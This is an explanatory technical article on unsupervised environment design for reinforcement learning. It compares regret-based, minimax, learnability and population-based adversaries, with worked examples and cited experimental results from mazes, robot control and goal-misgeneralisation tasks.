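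Minimax and regret adversaries rank levels identically if the best possible return is the same number c on every level, because regret is then c minus the agent's return. A minimax adversary is therefore reasonable when the designer has limited its powers so that a good agent could do about equally well on every level. Regret is useful when nobody knows what those limits should be.

### The decision rules behind the rewards

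Decision theorists have long studied how to choose when nobody can assign probabilities to the possible circumstances. Dennis and colleagues match each of the three rewards to one of their rules. Domain randomisation over all levels equally follows the principle of insufficient reason, which they trace to Laplace: treat every case as equally likely and maximise the average. The minimax adversary follows Wald's maximin rule. An adversary that earns regret corresponds to minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951:

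min over π of [ max over θ ∈ Θ of Regret(π, θ) ]

The rules differ in how they compare the agent in the table with an alternative policy that earns 0 on the impossible maze, 0.85 on the easy one and 0.75 on the hard one. Maximin ranks them equally, since the worst case is 0 for both. With equal weights on the three mazes, the alternative has the higher average, 0.53 against 0.42. But if fewer than about 18% of the solvable mazes are hard, the original policy has the higher average, despite failing most of the hard ones. Minimax regret ranks the alternative higher however often each maze comes up, because its largest regret is 0.15, compared with 0.6 for the original policy.

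Dennis and colleagues prove a more general result for tasks with a clear difference between success and failure. They assume that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of returns within either group, and that some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. Every minimax regret policy then succeeds on all those levels, because failing any of them gives a regret at least as large as the gap, whereas the policy they assume exists has a regret smaller than the gap on every level.

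The other two rules lack this property, as two small examples in the same work show. In the first, one policy earns 0 on both levels, and another earns 100 on one level and −1 on the other. Maximin selects the first policy, which never succeeds, because its worst score is 0 rather than −1. In the second example, a steady policy earns 75 on all five levels, which counts as success. Five rivals each earn 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth, with each rival failing on a different level. Each rival averages 80 over the levels, so domain randomisation selects a policy that fails on one of them. The same happens under any other distribution over the levels, because at least one rival still averages 80 or more. Minimising the largest regret selects the steady policy, because its largest regret is 25 and every rival's is 100.

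### PAIRED: estimating regret with a second agent

Computing regret requires the best possible return on a level, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second learning agent, the antagonist. In their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), the protagonist is the agent they want to train.

In each round, the adversary builds a maze on a grid of 13 by 13 squares. It places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks, and it sees the whole grid while it works. The agent and the antagonist, which see only a patch of five by five squares, then each play the maze several times. PAIRED estimates the regret as

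best return of the antagonist in any run − average return of the agent

The adversary and the antagonist receive this regret as their reward, and the agent receives its negative. All three update their policies before the next round. If the antagonist's best run on the hard maze earns 0.8, the adversary gets 0.5. On the impossible maze, the agent and the antagonist both score 0, so the adversary gets nothing. Dennis and colleagues also tried training the agent and the antagonist on the ordinary maze score while the adversary still learned from regret. This produced more complex behaviour. They attribute the difference to noise in the regret signal, since neither player can observe or control how the other does.

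In the 2020 experiments, the routes in PAIRED's mazes grew longer during training, and so did the routes the agent solved. With random levels or a minimax adversary, the solved routes stayed short. The researchers then tested the agents on human-designed mazes. In Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, minimax agents in 10% and agents trained on random levels in none. In Maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. The minimax comparison used the same kind of adversary without the antagonist, so it isolates the effect of the reward fairly well.

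Each percentage comes from only 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs, so 18% means nine successes. But no adversary built the test mazes, so the advantage can't come from agents learning the patterns in one adversary's mazes. PAIRED was still far from its theoretical aim, since its agents failed most trials in solvable mazes.

Dennis and colleagues also tested a simulated one-legged hopping robot whose joints the adversary could twist. Over 300 rounds of training, they raised the adversary's strength from 10% to 100% of the robot's own. At full strength, the minimax adversary drove the robot's return to zero and kept it there. The PAIRED adversary applied the same twists to two robots and received no reward for twists that defeated both, so the task remained feasible. The researchers then changed the robot's mass and friction, which neither adversary could control, and the PAIRED-trained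 robot earned a higher return than the minimax-trained one. Jaques and Dennis report a similar benefit from a later, improved version of PAIRED that built practice websites. Agents trained on those sites completed 75% of a standard set of web tasks, four times the rate of the strongest competing curriculum.

### The guarantee at a Nash equilibrium

The theoretical case for regret assumes that training settles at a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own. The agent's strategy is a policy, and the adversary's is a distribution over levels, because it may need to choose among several levels at random. If the adversary's reward is the agent's true regret, then at equilibrium the agent's regret on every level in Θ is at most the minimax regret. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised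 Environment Design*, note that such an equilibrium always exists when both sides have finitely many options.

The argument is short. Let π* be the agent's policy at equilibrium and Λ* the adversary's distribution. Then for any level θ in Θ and any other policy π′:

Regret(π*, θ)
≤ average over Λ* of Regret(π*, ·)
≤ average over Λ* of Regret(π′, ·)
≤ max over θ′ ∈ Θ of Regret(π′, θ′)

The first inequality holds because the adversary could otherwise gain by switching to θ, and the second because the agent could otherwise gain by switching to π′. The third holds because an average never exceeds the maximum. Since π′ can be any policy, it can be the one with the smallest maximum regret.

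If the two policies compared earlier were the only ones available, the minimax regret would be 0.15. An agent at equilibrium would then earn at least 0.85 on the easy maze and 0.75 on the hard one. For tasks with clear success and failure, *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the agent can solve every solvable level at equilibrium. The regret bound is weak if even the best policy has a large regret on some level, as happens when the agent can't tell apart two levels that require different actions.

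Each premise can fail in practice. Like the maximin guarantee, the bound doesn't extend to levels outside Θ. Training may also never reach an equilibrium, as Dennis and colleagues acknowledge.

Each side must also find its best reply, which a learned adversary may fail to do. In one variant of PAIRED, the adversary chose what to put in each square of the grid, one square at a time. Agents trained this way solved routes of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the version described above. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained adversary of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes. Neither player can reach the goal in such mazes, so the adversary gets no signal about which mazes would be better.

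Finally, the adversary's reward must be the true regret, and PAIRED's estimate of it is only as good as the antagonist. Suppose the agent and the antagonist have both mastered the easy maze, both average 0.3 on the hard one, and the adversary always chooses the easy one. If regret is estimated from both players' average returns, it is 0 on every maze, so the adversary gains nothing by switching, and neither player can improve on the maze they have mastered. The three learners are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, even though the agent's true regret on the hard maze is 0.6.

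The proof for PAIRED excludes such cases by requiring that the adversary and the antagonist choose their best reply jointly. Here, they could do better together if the antagonist learned the hard maze and the adversary chose it. Without joint choice, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the agent does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which guarantees little if the antagonist is weak. They also tried versions without a fixed antagonist, in which the best performer on each maze took that role. These versions did worse than standard PAIRED, though better than random levels or minimax, which the researchers take as a sign that coordination matters in practice too.

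*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related criticism, that PAIRED can leave the antagonist without a learning signal, so that it estimates regret badly. A method called FARR avoids this by training a new policy to its best performance on every level it evaluates. This takes a lot of compute on tasks that are slow to learn.

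### Replacing "if it converges" with a proof

Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, think that PAIRED is unlikely to reach a Nash equilibrium. PAIRED's proof assumes that the agent chooses from a finite list of policies. But training adjusts the weights of the agent's and adversary's neural networks, and the resulting problem lacks the structure that convergence proofs normally need.

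Their solution is to give the adversary a much simpler job. Instead of building levels with a network, it assigns probabilities y₁, …, y_N to a fixed list of N levels. The two sides then play

min over x of [ max over y of Σ yᵢ · Regret(x, θᵢ) + α · H(y) ]

Here x is the weights of the agent's network, and H(y) = −Σ yᵢ log yᵢ is the entropy of the adversary's distribution, which is highest when all levels are equally likely. The number α sets how much entropy counts. Without the entropy term, the adversary's best reply would normally put all its probability on one level, and a tiny change in the agent could switch it to another. The term gives the adversary exactly one best reply, which makes each level's probability proportional to exp(regret/α) and changes smoothly as the agent learns. With α at 0.2, for example, the adversary would choose the hard maze about 90% of the time, the easy one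 6% and the impossible one 4%.

The agent and the adversary learn at the same time, but the adversary takes much larger steps, so it can stay close to its best reply while the agent changes slowly. Monette and colleagues prove that this procedure finds a policy where the gradient of the objective is almost zero, even when the adversary replies as well as it can, and they give an upper limit on the number of steps this takes.

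The proof has several conditions:

- The list of levels is finite and stays the same throughout training, episodes have a maximum length, and rewards are bounded.
- The agent's network is smooth and gives every action at least a small probability. The adversary likewise gives every level at least a small probability.
- The adversary's reward is regret or the negative of the agent's return, so that the agent's gain is the adversary's loss.
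- Both sides use plain gradient steps, at suitably different rates and with enough runs per step.

The result is also weaker than the equilibrium in the previous argument. An almost flat slope means that small changes to the network bring almost no improvement, but a very different policy could still be much better. The agent's regret could therefore exceed the minimax regret on some levels. The theorem also applies only to the best policy found during training, which may not be the last one.

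In their experiments, Monette and colleagues drop several of the conditions because performance is better without them. The practical version can replace low-scoring levels with new ones and use standard reinforcement learning algorithms. In small mazes where the exact regret can be computed, it performed far better than the other methods on CVaR, which here means average performance on the worst x% of solvable levels. On XLand-Minigrid, a harder set of grid tasks, it solved considerably more tasks than earlier methods only when the adversary's reward was learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The convergence proof doesn't cover that reward.

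### Finding the rare levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether a regret-seeking adversary finds the levels that matter, because they define those levels in advance. They study goal misgeneralisation, where an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. For example, if a mouse is trained to find cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner, it may learn to go to the corner instead. Going to the corner is then a proxy goal, which produces the same behaviour as the true goal whenever the cheese is there. The researchers use the term "distinguishing levels" for levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

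Training on random levels can miss the problem for the same reason it can miss a rare side wind. Let returns lie between 0 and 1, and let a share s of the training levels be distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most s on average. If training stops within ε of the best possible average return and s is at most ε, this mouse counts as fully trained. An adversary rewarded for regret would choose distinguishing levels until the mouse stopped failing them. When the agent can see the whole level, one policy can be optimal on every level, so the minimax regret is zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy whose maximum regret is at most ε is then also within ε of the best average return on every distribution of levels in the space. The proof assumes that the reward is correct even in rare levels, but a designer who never thought of those levels may not have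 ensured this.

They tested this in three environments:

- In Cheese in the Corner, distinguishing levels have the cheese somewhere other than the corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, they have the cheese and the dish in different places.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns reward for opening chests with keys. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting them.

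The share of distinguishing levels in the random source ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Domain randomisation trained on this source directly. Robust prioritised level replay stored the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret and trained only on those. ACCEL did the same but also made small random edits to stored levels, which let it produce more useful ones. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. Each method used one of two regret estimates, based on either the exact best return, computed by a graph algorithm, or the best return the agent had ever achieved on that level.

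With domain randomisation, the mouse pursued the proxy goal unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of the source in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, or about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. It still did well on ordinary levels and reached the proxy goal on distinguishing ones, so it had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method prevented the mouse from pursuing the proxy goal at a 1% share, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every share above zero. The test levels came from a random generator rather than the adversary's store, so these gains are not limited to levels the adversary selected.

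In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomisation gradually overcame the problem at a share of 0.1% when training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. However, this environment favours the proxy goal by design, since the mouse's input represents the dish six times and the cheese once. When the input represented each once, all the methods were fairly robust, including domain randomisation.

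The regret-based methods failed when the adversary couldn't find the levels it needed. When the share of distinguishing levels was low enough, most of these methods too produced agents that pursued the proxy goal, and maps of the trained mice's performance show cheese positions where a mouse does badly. At a share of 0%, the standard adversaries had no distinguishing levels to store or copy. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's edits move the cheese freely or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL prevented agents from pursuing the proxy goal even at 0%.

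Poor regret estimates caused a different failure in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it estimated regret from the best return achieved so far. Chests are scarce in distinguishing levels, so the mouse rarely achieves a high return there by chance. The estimate of the best possible return therefore stays too low, and the levels appear to have little regret. ACCEL's edits seem to have worsened the problem by producing more of the levels that this estimate wrongly favoured.

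## Checking that the adversary picks levels worth learning from

Computing an agent's regret on a level requires the best possible return on that level. Finding that return usually means solving the problem that training is meant to solve, so designers rely on estimates outside simple mazes. Bad estimates harm training and also weaken the guarantee that bounds the agent's regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this bound loosens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of the maximum regret.

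### Two estimates of regret

Replay methods such as prioritised level replay and ACCEL avoid the expense of PAIRED's second agent by using something the first agent already has. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a value function V alongside the policy, which predicts the agent's return from what it currently observes. Each step then brings a small surprise:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

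Here oₜ is the observation at step t and rₜ the reward. The surprise is positive if the step went better than V predicted.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) proposed two scores based on V, for a run of T steps:

positive value loss = (1/T) Σₜ max( 0, Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ )

maximum Monte Carlo = (1/T) Σₜ ( R_max − V(oₜ) )

For each step, positive value loss adds up the surprises from that step onwards, giving later ones less weight through γ and a second factor λ. It replaces negative totals with zero, then averages the totals over the run. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the predicted return from R_max, the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. This "best return so far" estimate misled ACCEL in Keys and Chests.

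Both scores can underestimate or overestimate regret. Suppose the agent always fails a solvable maze and V correctly predicts a return of 0. The return never exceeds the prediction and R_max is 0, so both scores are 0, although the true regret may be 0.9. Suppose instead that the agent always gets a return of 1 on another maze but V predicts 0.8. Maximum Monte Carlo gives this maze a score of 0.2, although the agent has nothing left to learn there.

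### Stores full of mastered levels

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked how often such errors occur in JaxNav, where a simulated robot must reach a goal among obstacles using laser range readings. They took the best agent trained by prioritised level replay with maximum Monte Carlo, ran it on random levels, and collected 2,500 of them, spread evenly from never solved to always solved. They then ran the agent on these levels again and compared each level's scores with its success rate p.

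Maximum Monte Carlo showed no correlation with learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. Learnability is highest for levels the agent solves half the time. Maximum Monte Carlo instead rose slightly with the success rate, so it favoured levels the agent could already solve. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that mastered levels often scored as high as useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause, since a robot that sees only its immediate surroundings can't predict its return well.

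They also looked at which levels the methods stored during training:

| Levels | Mean success rate | Mean learnability (maximum 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Level replay, positive value loss | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Level replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Selected by learnability | 0.59 | 0.22 |

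A learnability of 0.01 means the agent almost always solved a level or almost always failed it. The regret-based methods filtered out many of the levels the agent failed, but replaced them mostly with levels it had mastered. By this measure, the levels they stored were hardly more instructive than random ones.

### Sampling by learnability

Learnability multiplies the success rate p, the chance that a run gives the agent a success to learn from, by 1 − p, which is how much the agent could still improve. This product is also the variance of a pass/fail result, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is. If we treat the agent's returns in the earlier three-maze example as rough success rates, the impossible maze scores 0, the easy one 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and the hard one 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Regret ranks the three mazes in the same order.

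The two measures rank harder mazes differently. If the agent solves one maze in 10% of runs and another in 50%, and a perfect agent would score 1 on both, their regrets are 0.9 and 0.5, but their learnabilities are 0.09 and 0.25. An adversary that maximizes regret picks the first maze, while one that maximizes learnability picks the second. For a beginner that never reaches any goal, learnability is 0 on every maze and can't guide the choice, whereas true regret would be highest on the easy maze.

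Rutherford and colleagues' method, Sampling for Learnability, chooses levels without a learned adversary. By default, it generates 5,000 random levels every 50 training updates, runs the current agent on all of them and keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p). The agent then trains on a mixture of these and new random levels. The extra runs add little time because they happen in parallel and need no gradient calculations. Training a single JaxNav robot took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ACCEL, and the researchers gave their own method fewer updates to compensate.

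With one robot, all the methods had similar average success over random solvable levels, but the learnability method did better on each agent's own worst levels in a CVaR-based comparison. Both results also held in a standard maze benchmark, where most methods performed alike on hand-designed mazes too. With four robots sharing a map, the regret-based methods failed to beat domain randomisation, and the learnability method beat them all.

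To test whether the problem lay in the theory or in the regret estimates, Rutherford and colleagues built an oracle. It used the same sampling procedure but scored levels by 1 − p and drew only from levels known to be solvable, which makes the score close to true regret. With one robot, the oracle matched the learnability method on both worst-case levels and a hand-designed test set. It did badly when it could also draw unsolvable levels, because those have the highest 1 − p. Swapping scores between methods gave consistent results. Replay methods that had used maximum Monte Carlo improved with the learnability score, and the learnability method got worse with positive value loss. In JaxNav, then, seeking regret was a sound aim, but the estimates of it were poor.

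That conclusion may not hold everywhere. On XLand-Minigrid, the harder grid tasks, a score that approximates true regret but is zero for unsolved levels did noticeably worse than learnability, although it had done equally well in JaxNav. Learnability's benefit comes only partly from excluding levels that the agent always or never solves. Picking uniformly among the remaining levels did worse than using p(1 − p), though it still beat the existing regret-based methods in both environments.

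Learnability in this form applies only to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. Monette and colleagues extend it to other rewards by using the variance of the agent's returns, but the environment must still be deterministic. *Actor-Curator* (2026) derives a closely related score, 2√(p(1 − p)), for language models trained on pass/fail rewards.

### Regret that training cannot remove

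An adversary that measures regret exactly can still pick levels the agent can't learn from. Beukman and colleagues give the example of two T-shaped mazes, where the agent walks down a corridor and must turn left or right. The goal is on the left in one maze and on the right in the other, and the agent can't see which maze it is in. It earns 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. The best it can do across both mazes is to toss a coin, which earns 0 on average. The best policy for either maze alone earns 1, so the agent's regret is 1.0 on each, and more training can't reduce it on both mazes at once.

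Suppose the adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, where the agent earns 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing. Regret on these mazes is at most 0.9, even if the agent always fails. A regret-seeking adversary therefore ends up choosing each T-maze half the time and never choosing an ordinary maze, although the agent could still learn to solve the ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

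The guarantee from the previous section still holds, but it is now almost worthless because it only limits regret to at most 1.0 on every level, and an agent that fails all the ordinary mazes satisfies that. The stronger result, that the agent succeeds wherever success is possible, doesn't apply, since no policy can make the correct turn every time in both T-mazes.

Beukman and colleagues propose solving a series of games, starting with the usual minimax regret game. Once that game has settled, they remove the levels the adversary was using and fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on them. The adversary then looks for the highest regret among the remaining levels, and the agent can still change its behaviour in all other situations. In the example, the agent keeps tossing its coin in the T-mazes and starts to learn ordinary mazes. They repeat these steps in further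 rounds, and prove that each round preserves the agent's regret on all removed levels and never raises the largest regret among the rest.

The ReMiDi algorithm (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) approximates this with a single policy and several stores of levels. It trains the policy on the first store for a fixed time and then fills the next one, rejecting levels that the agent can't tell apart from earlier ones. On each new level, it updates the policy only from the part of the run where the agent's observations differ from anything in the earlier stores.

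Beukman and colleagues compared ReMiDi with level replay, using exact regret for the maze comparisons:

- With T-mazes available, level replay trained almost entirely on them and did poorly on ordinary test mazes. ReMiDi began with T-mazes, moved on, and did better.
- When the adversary could blindfold the agent, level replay trained almost entirely on blindfolded levels. Its agents still solved many test mazes, though fewer than ReMiDi's.
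- In a game with 64 levers, one of them correct, the adversary could hide the answer and multiply the stakes by ten. Both methods produced agents that guessed when the answer was hidden. When it was visible, ReMiDi's agents always chose correctly, but those trained with level replay failed.
- Simulated robots faced either a walking task or a single high-stakes guess. On undisturbed walking, a four-legged robot scored 257 with ReMiDi and −50 with level replay, and a two-legged one scored 344 and 126.

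The lever game is the clearest case, because both agents satisfy minimax regret and only one is useful. But Beukman and colleagues designed all these tasks to contain irreducible regret, and they say stagnation had rarely been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy could often do well on every level. Another is that the usual regret estimates are too inaccurate to consistently identify the levels with the highest regret, so better estimates could make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also requires checking whether a series of observations could have come from an earlier level. The researchers could compute this exactly in their tasks, but designers of complex environments often can't.

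### Coin flips and learning progress

Learnability doesn't solve the T-maze problem. An agent that turns left or right at random succeeds half the time in each maze, so both mazes score 0.25, the highest possible value. An agent that always turned left would succeed every time in one maze and never in the other, so both would score 0. But if the level's outcome is random, for example because the goal moves at random after the agent has turned, the success rate is 50% whatever the agent does, and a method that selects by learnability would keep the level indefinitely.

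The weakness is greatest when chance produces a success rate near one half. Guessing among 64 levers succeeds 1.6% of the time, which gives a learnability of only 0.015, so a learnability-based method would largely avoid the levels that level replay got stuck on.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, by Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, acknowledges the coin-flip problem and suggests also measuring how fast the success rate changes. If the agent's success rate on a level rises from 30% to 50%, the agent is learning something there, but if the rate stays at 50% for a long time, it probably isn't. *PACE* (2026) instead uses the change in the agent's parameters as a sign of progress. This avoids relying on the value function, but random rewards can also change the parameters, so a large change doesn't prove that the agent has learned anything useful.

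### How selection distorts the agent's beliefs

An adversary can mislead the agent by choosing a useful level too often. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car on roads that may have invisible ice. Ice is rare, but practice on it is valuable, so an adversary might include a lot of it. The car may then learn that ice is common and drive very slowly in good weather.

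Let θ be a hidden fact about the level, such as where the ice is, and τ everything the agent has observed so far. By Bayes' rule,

P(θ | τ) ∝ P(θ) · P(τ | θ)

The adversary changes P(θ), how often each hidden fact θ occurs. This does no harm when only one θ fits the agent's observations, but when several fit, the agent learns to act on the adversary's frequencies instead of the real ones.

In one experiment, the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana, without knowing which is correct. The apple is correct 70% of the time and earns 3 when it is, while the banana is correct the other 30% of the time and earns 10. Always choosing the apple therefore earns 2.1 on average, and always choosing the banana earns 3.0. The apple is the better choice only if it is correct more than about 77% (10/13) of the time. An adversary that seeks regret keeps changing how often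 each fruit is correct, so the better choice keeps changing. Level replay gave the worst results in this task. Domain randomisation kept the real frequencies, but its return levelled off at about 1.0 because the agent struggled to get through the rooms.

The simplest fix is to let the adversary choose the rooms but to sample which fruit is correct at its real frequency. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding, and it worked well for the fruit. It works less well for ice, because the adversary can no longer give the car extra practice on it.

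Their method for such cases, SAMPLR, lets the adversary choose icy tracks but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's exact position and motion. It redraws the ice according to how often ice really occurs and what the agent has experienced so far, then simulates the result of the agent's action. The agent learns from this result, so it practises in the situations that icy tracks produce while learning from consequences that match the real odds.

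Jiang and colleagues trained cars on tracks with ice on about 6% of tiles on average, then tested them on longer Formula 1 tracks:

| Ice on the test track | Domain randomisation | Level replay | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real frequency | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

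SAMPLR matched naive grounding in realistic conditions and did much better on very icy tracks. Ordinary level replay did worst throughout. Its adversary showed the cars less ice than random selection did, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to returns being higher on dry tracks, since estimated regret grows with returns. The expected bias was the opposite, towards too much ice and overly cautious cars, which is a reason to measure what the adversary selects instead of guessing.

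SAMPLR requires a simulator that can restart from any state and a designer who knows the real frequencies, whereas minimax regret is attractive mainly when nobody knows them. Beukman and colleagues point out that SAMPLR also assumes the adversary gives every realistic level at least some chance, which isn't true of an adversary that keeps choosing levels with irreducible regret.

### Better estimates and generated worlds

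Later work has tried to fix the regret estimate itself. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, by Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, starts from mazes that contain a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, but in a few the door blocks the only route. Those few require a new skill, and the usual scores tend to miss them. Positive value loss is high when the agent does better than it expected, but on a level that is harder than it looks, the agent does worse. Maximum Monte Carlo needs at least one successful run, which is unlikely on the hardest levels.

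Their estimate, maximised negative advantage, looks for bad surprises. At any point in a run, the rewards so far plus the value function's prediction for the rest give a running estimate of the total return. The score is based on

highest running estimate over a stretch of steps − running estimate at the end of that stretch

averaged over stretches of different lengths throughout the run. If the agent is close to the goal and expects 0.8, then finds the door locked and expects 0.2, the difference is 0.6. The reasoning is that a position worth 0.8 shows that a return of 0.8 was achievable. This gives a true lower bound on regret if the environment involves no chance and the value function is correct. Since the value function may be too optimistic about impossible levels, Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. That also discards solvable levels the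 agent has yet to solve for the first time, just as learnability does.

In the mazes with keys, level replay did extremely badly with either of the older scores. With the new one, it did better than every other replay method, including ACCEL. Selecting by learnability also did poorly. Mead and colleagues think this is because learnability depends only on the outcome of a run, not on what happened during it. A maze that the agent solves half the time gets the same learnability whether or not solving it requires the key.

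The best results came from combining the new score with a learned adversary that builds the maze while the agent explores it, adding only the parts that come into view, so the adversary gets feedback on its choices throughout the run. This method's advantage over replay grew when the researchers enlarged the training mazes from 13 by 13 squares to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21, where random generation rarely produces a useful maze. But training took about four times as long, and the researchers matched the methods on agent updates rather than computing time.

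Mitsides and colleagues use learnability in a much larger space of levels. Their system, DiCode, prompts a language model to write code for new versions of Craftax, a survival game in which players gather resources, make tools and fight. DiCode uses learnability to choose an existing level as a starting point, then gives the language model a description of that level and the agent's success rates. The agent reached an average return of 48.55 on unseen worlds of the original game, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative.

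Only part of that gain came from selecting levels for learnability. With starting levels chosen at random, the return was still 46.44. It fell to 42.82 when the language model could set goals but not change the world, so the ability to change the world mattered more. Learnability had a much larger effect on late skills. The agent defeated the gnome warrior, an advanced enemy, in 14.7% of games with learnability-based selection and 0.6% without it.

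Mitsides and colleagues also had to make sure that the success rate reflected how hard a level was. Craftax gives many small rewards for things like eating and collecting wood, and agents pursued these instead of the generated level's goal, so levels they had ignored looked too hard. To prevent this, the researchers added a bonus for reaching the goal, set to at least twice the agent's recent return in the original game.

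### What to monitor

A designer can detect many of these problems by looking at the levels the adversary chooses. The designer can periodically freeze the agent, run it several times on each of a sample of those levels, and count how many it always, sometimes and never solves. The same counts for random levels give a baseline. An average success rate isn't enough, because 50% could mean that the agent solves every level about half the time, or that it always solves half the levels and never solves the rest. DiCode's average stayed near 50% throughout training, which is compatible with either.

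If the share of mastered levels is well above the baseline, as in the stores that Rutherford and colleagues examined, the regret estimate probably gives higher scores to levels the agent already solves. The levels the agent never solves need a second check, since some may be impossible and others too hard for now. In mazes, a route-finding program can show which are impossible. Elsewhere, the designer can train a separate agent on a few of them, although that agent's failure doesn't prove that a level is impossible. The designer also needs enough runs, because an agent that solves a level 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of failing ten runs in a row.

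Among the levels that the agent sometimes solves, the designer should track whether success rates rise with practice. Flat rates may mean that outcomes depend on chance, that the agent can't tell the levels apart, or that the agent has become worse at learning. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents on Kinetix, a large family of physics puzzles. In the most complex version, level replay kept giving high scores to levels with low success rates and low learnability. This looked like regret stagnation, but the agents' value functions had also become worse at ranking situations by the return that followed. When the researchers changed how the agent learned without changing the selection rule, success rates rose and the scores fell, so at least some of those levels were still worth learning from. Comparing predicted with actual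 returns during training helps the designer tell whether the agent has stopped learning or there is nothing left to learn from the level.

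## Using one adversary or many

Even an adversary that chooses hard, solvable and instructive levels can teach the agent the wrong lesson if the agent can predict its choices. Researchers have most often tried to fix this by training the agent against several adversaries instead of one.

### A game with two winds

Suppose the walking robot faces a strong wind that blows from either the north or the south for a whole run, and it must choose a stance before it knows which. Bracing for one direction earns 10 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. A careful stance earns 7 either way.

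| Stance | North wind | South wind | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brace north | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Brace south | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Careful | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The maximin rule selects the careful stance. But a robot trained against an adversary that always sends a north wind learns to brace north instead. It gets the maximum return of 10 in training and 0 when the wind comes from another direction.

To see how much variety the robot needs, let q be the chance of a north wind. The average returns are then

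brace north: 10q
brace south: 10(1 − q)
careful: 7

The careful stance has the highest average return only when q, the chance of a north wind, is between 0.3 and 0.7. Bracing north is better above that range, and bracing south is better below it. If the north wind blows 80% of the time, a robot that maximises its average return braces north, earns 8 on average and falls over in every south wind.

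Game theorists call a strategy pure if it always makes the same choice, and mixed if it assigns probabilities to several choices. This game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot braces north. The adversary then does better with a south wind, so the robot braces south, and the adversary goes back to the north. If the adversary can mix, there is an equilibrium in which the robot always takes the careful stance and the adversary keeps q between 0.3 and 0.7.

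The order of commitment makes the same point in numbers:

max over stances of [ min over winds of return ] = 7
min over winds of [ max over stances of return ] = 10

The robot gains 3 points from knowing the wind in advance. If the adversary may choose a probability q instead of a single wind, the second value also falls to 7 and the advantage disappears.

Co-training with a single adversary doesn't reliably produce a robust policy, because the two sides can keep cycling through the same strategies as each adapts to the other. The randomness that learned policies usually have doesn't help much. In robot control, a typical adversary draws each push from a bell curve around some preferred force. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that if the curve is narrow, the robot can lean against the preferred force. If it is wide, pushes from north and south cancel out within a run. Neither gives the robot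 practice with a steady wind from an unknown side, which would require the adversary to draw the direction once and keep it for the whole run.

### The experiment with three and five adversaries

A population of adversaries provides this kind of randomness. In Robustness via Adversary Populations (RAP), a method by Vinitsky and colleagues, the agent faces one adversary in each run, drawn uniformly at random from the population. Each adversary learns only from the runs it took part in. In the wind game, three adversaries are enough as long as they don't all send the same wind, because the chance of a north wind is then one third or two thirds.

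The method does not force the adversaries to differ. The researchers rely on different random starting weights and learning from different runs to make them behave differently. If all the adversaries reacted to the robot in the same way, the population would amount to one adversary. Other learned attackers also face this risk. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports an experiment in which language-model attackers kept only 61–63% of their original variety after training.

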